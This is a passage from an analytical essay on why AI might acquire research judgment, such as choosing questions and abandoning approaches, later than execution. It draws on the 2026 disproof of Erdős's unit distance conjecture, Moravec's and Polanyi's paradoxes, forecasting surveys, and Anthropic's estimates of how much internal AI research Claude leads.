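pairs, where $c$ is a positive constant. As $n$ grows, the exponent sinks back towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of any arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved this false by constructing arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified proof in which that amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. It is tiny, but the conjecture allowed no fixed gain at all.

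The model's method came from algebraic number theory. Each grid point corresponds to a complex number $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, and number theorists study many larger number systems like this one. In those systems a number behaves like a point with many coordinates, and the model showed how to find very many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate puts the points back on a flat surface with their unit distances intact. The method required an endless series of systems with more and more coordinates that stay fairly simple in other respects. Number theorists already knew how to build such series and had used them to design codes and pack spheres.

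Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, lists four things a mathematician would have had to do to find the proof, only one of which requires broad knowledge.

| What the mathematician had to do | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Spend a long time on the problem | Attention |
| Try seriously to disprove the conjecture | Willingness to doubt what most experts believed |
| Explore larger number systems | Patience with an approach that looks unpromising |
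| Recognise that existing theory supplies the series of systems | Knowledge of a specialised part of number theory |

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the paper's nine authors, had much of the relevant knowledge and had looked for a counterexample in larger number systems, but gave up. Tsimerman even thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but considered that approach "very scary" and likely to fail. Will Sawin explains why stopping would have seemed sensible. The natural first step is to replace the grid with one fixed larger system, but any such system gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a series of them would do better.

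The model's advantage was partly persistence. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, found that it spent most of its effort looking for a way to build a counterexample and tried ideas from a wide range of mathematics before one worked. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may be able to explore difficult territory for longer without being overwhelmed.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to bring them together. Her claim is easy to believe in hindsight, and nobody can test it now. If Wood is right, the model's broad knowledge replaced a team that would never have met, more than it replaced any individual's insight.

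Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length of the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a very short hint, but a valuable one when almost everybody expects the statement to be true. Gowers guesses that this proof needs only a few short hints, and that AI has a clear advantage on such problems because it knows so much and can readily try ideas that will probably fail. He does not expect the advantage to stay limited to such problems for long.

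The achievement involved only some parts of research judgment. The model chose a good approach and did not abandon it too early, but Erdős had chosen the question 80 years earlier. Daniel Litt, another of the paper's authors, notes that the best mathematics AI has done independently has come from working through lists of problems that people wrote. In a 2026 interview with the investment firm a16z, Litt argued that models combine known techniques well but still struggle to identify the right questions.

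### Knowing that a connection matters

Mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that tries many connections, because a proof shows whether each one works. Terence Tao said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that AI had helped solve about 50 of Erdős's problems, typically by combining an obscure technique with a known result. But in systematic attempts on all the open problems, the success rate was only 1% or 2%. Stronger models have probably raised that rate since. Even at 1%, the method is practical if failed attempts take little effort to generate and check. If each attempt required a clinical trial like the one for fish oil, a 1% rate would mean about a hundred trials for every success.

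Tao also warned that companies publicise successes and rarely disclose failures, so announced discoveries are a poor guide to how often the method works. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by looking for changes in the overall pace of discovery. Companies may also be withholding some discoveries, which would make a count of public results too low.

In some research, the goal is to find a connection rather than to solve a listed problem. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson gave Patel the example of the Langlands program, a long effort to find links between distant parts of mathematics. People can prove theorems about such a link, but they have to judge for themselves whether it was the right one to draw. Sanderson expects AI to be very useful there, with a good deal of human guidance. People played a similar role after the unit distance proof.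 Smithsonian magazine reports that Sawin soon found a better arrangement, and that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's conjectures. People found these further uses for the connection the model had made, though nobody has shown that the model couldn't have found them too.

Nobody knows how many valuable connections are left to find. Tao's impression is that existing methods often solve about 80% of the problem in a paper in a top mathematics journal, and the authors have to invent something for the rest. But a lot of useful research needs no invention. In TasteVal, both experts and models did well mostly by combining published methods. For work like that, knowing more methods than anyone else could be a large part of good judgment.

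### Fashions and missing failures

A model that learns from published papers may also learn what their authors wrongly believed. According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that AI was only filling in gaps between known facts, and that real breakthroughs would require it to question its training data and take counterintuitive approaches. But the unit distance proof shows that filling a gap can be enough to overturn a consensus. It joined existing pieces of theory, and it contradicted what Erdős and most experts had believed for decades.

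One case doesn't show that models usually resist prevailing opinion. This case was also easy in one respect, because an open conjecture can only be true or false, so the unpopular option was obvious. A field's fashions are harder to escape when they determine which questions people ask. Access to many papers also doesn't guarantee that a model will draw on them widely. In *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals' citations overlapped with new papers only about a quarter as much as humans' citations did.

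The lack of published failures is probably a bigger handicap. Suppose 20 teams try to apply a method from one field to another, one succeeds, and only that team publishes. A model with access to every paper has data on one success and no failures, when the true success rate is one in 20. An experienced researcher may have heard about several of the failures from colleagues.

Ignorance of past failures may have helped with the unit distance problem, because news of Tsimerman's unsuccessful attempt would have wrongly discouraged anyone who heard it. Such ignorance does little harm when a model needs only some more reasoning to rule out a wrong idea, but it does much more when each idea takes days of computing to test. AI companies could reduce the problem by giving models their internal records of abandoned experiments, which outside researchers can't read.

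## Why a skill might come late: evolution, data and feedback

Whether AI will keep lagging in judgment depends on why it lags. The usual explanations are evolution, unwritten knowledge, scarce data and slow feedback. They lead to different predictions about which research skill will come last, so the order in which AI has acquired skills so far is some evidence for which explanation is right.

### Moravec's paradox

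In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but engineers could barely give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement for up to a billion years, so people find them effortless and don't notice how complex they are. Abstract thought, in his account, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard only because people are still bad at it.

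Moravec's paradox seems to predict that AI will acquire research judgment early. In a chemistry laboratory, AI should be able to choose experiments long before a robot can handle the glassware. For research done entirely on computers, the paradox predicts very little, because writing code and choosing questions are both recent skills in evolutionary terms.

A defender could reply that judgment only looks recent. Moravec described reasoning as a thin layer that works because of much older, unconscious knowledge. A researcher's feeling that a project is going nowhere may draw on the same abilities an animal uses to decide when to leave a poor feeding ground. But programming presumably rests on old abilities too, such as keeping track of causes and effects. The reply works only if judgment relies on old abilities more than programming does. Without a way to measure that, the paradox is compatible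 with AI acquiring either skill first.

Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that AI researchers mostly discuss two of the four combinations of easy or hard for humans and easy or hard for AI.

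| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring an image's brightness (rarely discussed) | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices (rarely discussed) |

The belief that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI can come from considering only a few examples, such as soccer and web search. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes the same criticism, and adds that AI occasionally progresses through the range of human ability on a small class of problems. It may be doing so now in experimental taste. Choosing research questions may be hard for both people and AI, since two researchers rating proposals for TASTE often disagreed about which was better.

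Computer vision fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. It was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind this advance predated Moravec's book, but that researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics processors. The timing depended more on hardware than on how long ago the skill evolved.

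### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. According to *Tacit knowledge and future work debate*, the economist David Autor brought this idea into the debate about automation in 2014. Autor (2022) explains that a programmer usually had to specify every step of a task in advance, but nobody knows the steps for making a compelling argument or recognising a friend in a baby photograph. Research judgment seems similar, since an experienced researcher may reject an idea within a minute and struggle to say why. On this view, we should expect AI to acquire every kind of judgment late.

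With machine learning, nobody has to write down the rules. Autor gives the example of identifying a chair. A rule that requires legs and a back excludes some stools, and a looser rule lets in tables, but a model can learn to recognise chairs from labelled photographs. The model still can't explain what it has learned, so Autor concludes that "computers now know more than they can tell us". In 2024, Autor's *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* argued that AI could combine rules with acquired experience to help more workers make decisions now reserved for elite experts.

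In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether examples can teach research judgment when instructions can't. They reduced recent articles in eight fields to short pitches that gave the question and the theory but no methods or results. Models had to predict which of four journal tiers had published each article. Guessing would score 25%. In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

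| Who judged the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, given criteria from experts (average) | 31.1% |
| Individual experts (average) | 36.2% |
| A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of the experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| A small model fine-tuned on 4,479 labelled pitches | 59.2% |

These results are roughly what Polanyi's idea would lead us to expect. Examples helped a lot and criteria only a little, and the model that had to state its reasons did worse than the one that only gave a verdict.

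The leading models were better at judging pitches than they appear from the table. When Gong and colleagues asked for the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time with no special training, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The leading models mainly had trouble matching the field's cutoffs between tiers. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

The fine-tuned models may also have learned which topics particular journals tend to publish, since all the management articles came from 19 journals. Gong and colleagues argue that models without fine-tuning would have done better if surface clues were enough, but those models had no chance to learn which topics go with which tier. Such clues probably account for some of the best model's 85.5% accuracy in psychology, which is surprisingly high for a judgment based on neither methods nor results.

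### Scarce data

If models can learn judgment from examples, the obstacle is finding them. Papers leave out most failures and rarely explain why the authors chose one question over another. Such choices are also infrequent. A researcher who takes up a new problem every year makes about 40 of them in a career, while a programmer may test new code dozens of times a day.

This explanation predicts that AI will acquire the parts of judgment in a different order. It should learn to design experiments fairly early, because methods sections describe designs in detail. It should learn last how to choose questions and when to abandon approaches.

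One objection is that a whole field makes many research choices, even if each researcher makes few in a career. Tong and colleagues, for example, built their citation test from 2.1 million papers. But a pair of papers by different authors shows only what two people chose to do, not what either of them turned down.

Data on one person's taste is scarce. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to compare 15 pairs of proposals each, then tried to predict each researcher's choices on ten more. Their system scored 69.3% on a measure that gave more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% when given the same 15 comparisons in its prompt.

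However, the system had already scored 68.0% before it used any of the researcher's own choices, and adding them improved its results by about one of the 70 test pairs. Nearly all of the accuracy came from a general model of what makes a proposal attractive. The researcher's choices helped more when the system used a weaker language model, raising its score from 53.8% to 61.3%. Some researchers did differ, since two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, but 15 examples were barely enough to learn such differences.

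### Slow feedback

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and research skills differ greatly in how well they satisfy these properties.

| Property | Writing code that has tests | Designing experiments for a scored problem | Choosing a research question |
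|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes | Yes, once they accept the score | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | No, minutes or hours | No, often years |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Yes, with enough processors | Only by running many projects |
| The score closely reflects quality | Mostly | If the noise is low | No, execution and luck also matter |
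| Answers can be ranked | By tests passed | Yes | Roughly |

Wei's example of a slow check is a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Karpathy describes verifiability as the extent to which an AI can practise, which requires many attempts, each with a fresh start. A model can attempt the same coding problem a thousand times in an afternoon, but it can't repeat a five-year research project that many times.

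Models also learn less per unit of work from long tasks. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from a mathematics competition. If the only feedback is whether the answer was right, the model learns at most one bit from that text. A research project might take thousands of times as much work before anyone could judge whether its question was a good choice.

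If the verification argument is right, AI will acquire execution first, then experimental taste on scored problems, and skill at choosing questions last, which is roughly the order the tests show.

Wei's own evidence for the law is weaker than this match. Wei notes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, but adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify tests to compare with. Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox, that researchers have mostly looked at the cases that fit, applies here too.

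SnyderBench is a better test of the law, and some of its results don't fit. No program can check whether a political science study design is convincing, yet models became very good at designing such studies. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that AI companies haven't trained directly for experimental taste either. Models can evidently improve at a skill that has no quick check, perhaps by learning from text or by applying what they learned from other tasks.

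### Ways around the obstacles

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key. For research decisions, the answer key can come from past decisions whose results are known.

AI agents produce such decisions in large numbers, and their logs include the failures that papers leave out. Pan and colleagues improved a model's choices on unseen tasks by training it on these records. But those decisions succeeded or failed within a single run, so the records contain no evidence about questions whose value appears years later.

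For outcomes that take longer to appear, researchers have used community signals, such as citations, that show how a field received a piece of work. Tong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on citations, which raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. More data kept helping, and some of what the model learned applied across fields.

| Test papers | Gain from training on computer science only | Gain from training on all fields |
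|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 9.3 points | 10.1 points |
| Mathematics | 3.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Physics | 6.5 points | 16.8 points |

Most of the possible gain in mathematics and physics therefore depended on examples from outside computer science. A new field with few papers would benefit less from this kind of training.

Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up, depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and aren't available to reviewers when they judge an idea. They prefer publication decisions, which come sooner. Training a model on those decisions introduces its own bias, because the model learns what editors accept. Neither signal covers questions that nobody pursued.

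Reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked well for Tong and colleagues but did much worse than plain fine-tuning for Gong and colleagues. Tong and colleagues had about 160 times as many examples, and their task was to choose between two papers rather than assign one of four tiers. Gong and colleagues' poor result in management is therefore weak evidence that judgment resists this kind of training.

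A model trained on old outcomes also learns old standards. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to journals having become more selective. The older training set was also a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the drop. Still, if it takes five years to tell whether a research question was worthwhile, the newest reliable examples will always be at least five years old.

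Fan and colleagues use hindsight more indirectly. A teacher model reads what happened after a proposal, including later papers and citations, and revises a set of written rules. A student model uses those rules to judge proposals without seeing that information. The student's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 53.3% when the teacher had no hindsight. Judging from the scores, the test probably had only 30 pairs, so the difference is about four pairs. The answers used for scoring came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence, so the student may have learned to agree with the panel rather than predict the outcome.

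Developers might not need special training data if skill at verifiable tasks carries over to judgment. The improvement in political science designs suggests that some of it does. But SnyderBench's scores for choosing questions showed no similar improvement. Extended reasoning, which helps so much in mathematics, also didn't help GPT-5.5 on Gong and colleagues' pitches. Across all eight fields, the model scored 31.2% with it and 32.3% without it.

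### Comparing the explanations with the observed order

| Explanation | What AI should acquire last | Fit with the tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's paradox | Physical laboratory work | Doesn't explain a gap within research done on computers |
| Polanyi's paradox | Every kind of judgment | Wrong about experimental taste, where the best models match experts |
| Scarce data | Choosing questions and abandoning approaches | Good |
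| Slow feedback | Choosing questions | Good, except for the rapid progress on designs that no program can check |

Scarce data and slow feedback are hard to separate as explanations for why a skill comes late, because fast feedback also produces data. An agent can attempt a scored task thousands of times and learn from every attempt. The two explanations give different predictions only where one obstacle is present without the other.

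Two cases suggest that missing data is a bigger obstacle than slow feedback. Papers gather citations slowly, but millions of citations already exist, and models learned to predict them well. In TasteVal, the score shows fairly quickly whether an experiment was worth continuing, but people rarely write down their decisions to cancel bad ones, and Fable 5.1 cancelled far fewer experiments than the experts did.

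That evidence is thin. Predicting which paper will be popular is easier than finding a good question, and Opus 5.0 began canceling more experiments after a small change to its instructions and waiting rules, without any new training data. If missing data is nevertheless the main cause, AI companies could make quick progress on the decisions their agents already log, such as when to give up on an experiment. They would have to wait much longer for good data on which questions were worth asking.

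## Past predictions that creativity and judgment would be automated last

The reasons people now give for expecting research judgment to come last resemble those behind earlier predictions about AI. Experts once thought that chess would require general intelligence, Go would require intuition, and art and mathematics would require creativity. AI has since made enough progress in all four to check those predictions.

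### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would "not be exclusively chess players" but would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's style of search, and strong players judge positions partly by feel. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, suggested that it might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's prediction.

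Go is more relevant to research taste than chess is, because AlphaGo automated a kind of judgment. It learned to estimate who would win from a given position, using millions of games it had played against itself. This is good evidence that a machine can acquire intuition. But each game had a clear winner, so AlphaGo is weak evidence about how soon a machine can do so where feedback takes years.

### Pictures and prose

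In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named three bottlenecks to automation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. They thought creativity would be hard to automate mainly because people can't state their creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. They gave writers and fine artists about a 4% chance of being automatable, mathematicians about 5% and telemarketers 99%.

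Nine years later, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion could turn a short description into a finished picture, and ChatGPT could write a passable story. These systems learned from examples, without anyone writing down creative values for them. The reason Frey and Osborne gave for their forecast has therefore failed more clearly than the forecast itself, which was about whole occupations. Many people still earn a living as writers and artists.

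The new image generators made the pictures, but people still decided which ones were worth making. Jason Allen, who won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a Midjourney image, told the US Copyright Office that it had taken at least 624 prompts. Allen had the idea, rejected hundreds of attempts and decided when to stop, while Midjourney did the rendering and much of the composition.

### What AI researchers expected

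Surveys are a better record than individual quotations because many people answer questions about the same tasks. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Of four jobs, the respondents expected their own to be automated last, by a wide margin. Their median estimate for AI research was 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons.

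Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Milestone | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| 2016 | Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | About 2023 |
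| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Late 2025 |
| 2016 | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and come up with the theorems | 2059 | Proofs in 2026, but mostly of statements people supplied |
| 2023 | Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Partly, on problems people chose |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | 2026 |
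| 2016 | Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140 | Not yet |

The predicted dates for intellectual work were far too late, but the predicted order has held up fairly well. AI managed essays before the Putnam competition, and the Putnam before research mathematics. It can't yet do the whole job of an AI researcher. Laundry is the exception to the order, which fits Moravec's point about physical skills.

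The gaps between the milestones were much shorter than expected. The 2016 respondents predicted 24 years between the essay and the Putnam, but the gap was about three. They predicted almost ten years between the Putnam and research mathematics, but the gap was about one, if we ignore the requirement to come up with the theorems. In this record, predictions of what comes last have been much more accurate than predictions of a long delay.

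The exact dates deserve little weight because they depend on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 17 years away if they asked for a year and 34 years away if they asked for a probability. The researchers surveyed may also have overestimated the difficulty of their own work. When asked in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), compared with 39 answers for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media.

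### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the recent case that is hardest to reconcile with the expectation that creative work will be automated late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, slightly later than the 2023 estimate. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

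According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any one year.

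Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. These figures don't support discounting AI's results as mostly counterexamples, which can depend more on patient search than on a new idea.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, the largest single release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his in two of the solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls both solutions "deeply creative". If creativity means finding an unexpected way to reach a known goal, the prediction that AI would acquire it last has failed.

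### Who chose the problems

People chose nearly all the problems. This is true by design for the count of 32 in 100, which includes a problem only if mathematicians have been writing about it. OpenAI's model also worked from a list. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 major open problems. Of a subset of 372, it fully solved 63%, or about 234, which is roughly 6% of all the problems it was given.

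At that success rate, a person would need good judgment about which problems to attempt. The model needed much less, because each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole list would have taken about 12,000 hours of computing, which a large AI company could run. Trying every problem removes the need to judge which ones are tractable, but whoever compiled the list had already judged which ones were important.

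Making such a list takes skill. While compiling Erdős's problems, Thomas Bloom sometimes had to work out the most sensible version of an ambiguous problem (Quanta Magazine, 2026). People may also contribute judgment while solving the problems. Epoch AI, which keeps a benchmark of open problems, declined to credit AI with one solution, partly because one of the solution's authors said that people had made some of the most important mathematical decisions. Outsiders mostly can't check how much direction people gave for OpenAI's results, because only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

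The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) jokingly imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan about his strange new identities. The joke works against the complaint, since mathematicians had in effect asked for these solutions by listing the problems as open. But Ramanujan came up with his identities himself, while OpenAI's model had a list of problems that mathematicians had already posed.

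### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but describe solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that a flood of answers will disrupt that process. They also note that years of training have traditionally taught people to formulate new questions as well as answer old ones.

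The declaration is mostly about what mathematics is for, not whether AI lacks judgment. An AI proof can contain a new idea that no person has yet absorbed. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them for many new things, which implies that the papers contain insights. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

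The declaration bears on research judgment in a narrower way. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that a mathematician could also pose good problems, because the same training produced both abilities. A model trained differently may have one ability without the other, so its proofs are weaker evidence that it can pose good problems than the same proofs by a person would be.

### Failed predictions or a moving definition

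A sceptic might conclude from this history that people keep underestimating AI, and that research judgment is the next skill they are wrong about. Or the sceptic might conclude that people redefine judgment whenever AI acquires part of it, so that their prediction can never be proved wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that each new achievement matters and name another that would.

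There is some evidence of this in mathematics. AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, sooner than most people had expected. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the reservation that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers rather than open questions. A year later AI was solving open questions, and the objection was instead that people had chosen the questions.

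But people emphasised choosing problems before AI succeeded at solving them, so the emphasis did not begin as a way to explain away a machine's achievement. The 2016 survey item on mathematical research included "generating the theorems to prove", and Olah's 2021 definition of taste centred on choosing problems. The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding.

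The charge of redefinition is stronger against broader versions of the claim. Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 version included experimental taste, and the best models in TasteVal now match or beat experts at it. Anyone who held the broad view in April 2025 but now says that only problem selection was ever real taste has changed the definition. It is fair to call the broad view partly wrong, at least for small problems with a clear score.

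### Which predictions people remember

People retell failed predictions because they make good stories, so a collection of them is a poor sample. In some of the most famous failures, people also expected automation too early, not too late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true.

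Past AI predictions can look too bold or too cautious, depending on which ones are selected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September, and four had been too bold, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site deliberately collects the loudest claims. Todd looked at forecasting panels and surveys from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's evidence is better for this purpose because the panels made their forecasts before anyone knew which would be interesting.

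A prediction that AI will acquire a particular skill last can be proven wrong as soon as AI acquires that skill, but it can't be confirmed until AI has acquired all the others. Until then, every resolved prediction of this kind will be a failure, even if some of the unresolved ones are correct.

### What the record should change

Even short-term forecasts have recently underestimated how fast AI's ability to execute tasks would improve. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest software time horizon at the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. With ten months of the year left, Cotra replaced her forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from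 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

Cotra's review is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than a cautious forecast implies. But the review concerns software tasks, so it gives no reason to expect judgment to catch up with execution. The gap between the two will widen if execution improves faster than expected and judgment doesn't.

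The effect on a forecast about problem selection can be put in rough numbers. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will reach expert level at choosing questions at least two years after it does so at execution. Those are odds of 3 to 2. The rule for updating them is

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{\text{old odds}}{L}$$

where $L$ is how many times more likely this historical record would be if the delay were going to be short. A value of about 1.5 seems reasonable, which lowers the 60% to 50%. It should be above 1 because the gaps between intellectual milestones turned out so much shorter than experts expected. It shouldn't be far above 1 because in chess, Go and most of the mathematics, people had set the goal, so AI could have succeeded at all of them and still been poor at setting goals.

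The record of past predictions should change forecasts of the date much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, about 70 years before the earliest regional median in the 2016 survey. They have long expected faster progress than most people do, and the forecast isn't settled. But the survey's prediction for the Putnam math competition was 24 years too late, so its later dates are little reason to think they are wrong.

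## Which research tasks AI does inside laboratories

Evidence about which research tasks people hand over to AI comes from work logs, experiments, surveys and company statements, because test scores and past forecasts can't show this. Logs show which tasks people delegated, but not whether AI could have done the rest. Experiments can measure the effect of a better model, but so far they have done so only on narrow tasks. Surveys mostly record how much faster people feel they work. Outsiders can rarely check company statements. Anthropic, which sells the models it describes, has published the most detail.

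### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic counts AI as leading at level 4, where it does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

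A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 tasks, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then researched how people and AI carry out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken them over. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

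The main weakness is that Claude did the rating, and even people might disagree about who led a task. The sampled documents may also include too few decisions such as dropping a project, because a researcher who decides this over lunch may leave no messages, while a coding task leaves many. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the underlying change. If Claude's involvement across tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, raising the average by about 0.8 of a level would be enough to increase the share of tasks above the level-4 line from 1% to 26%.

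A single percentage can't show which tasks Claude leads. Claude could lead nearly all of the debugging and none of the decisions about direction. Other evidence from Anthropic suggests a somewhat similar division. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

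Some of the work AI does inside laboratories takes judgment as well as execution. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. Claude needed research judgment to design tests that could tell possible causes apart and to decide when it had found the answer. But the engineer had chosen the problem, and Claude could quickly check whether a fix worked by seeing whether the crash recurred.

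### Who suggests the better next step

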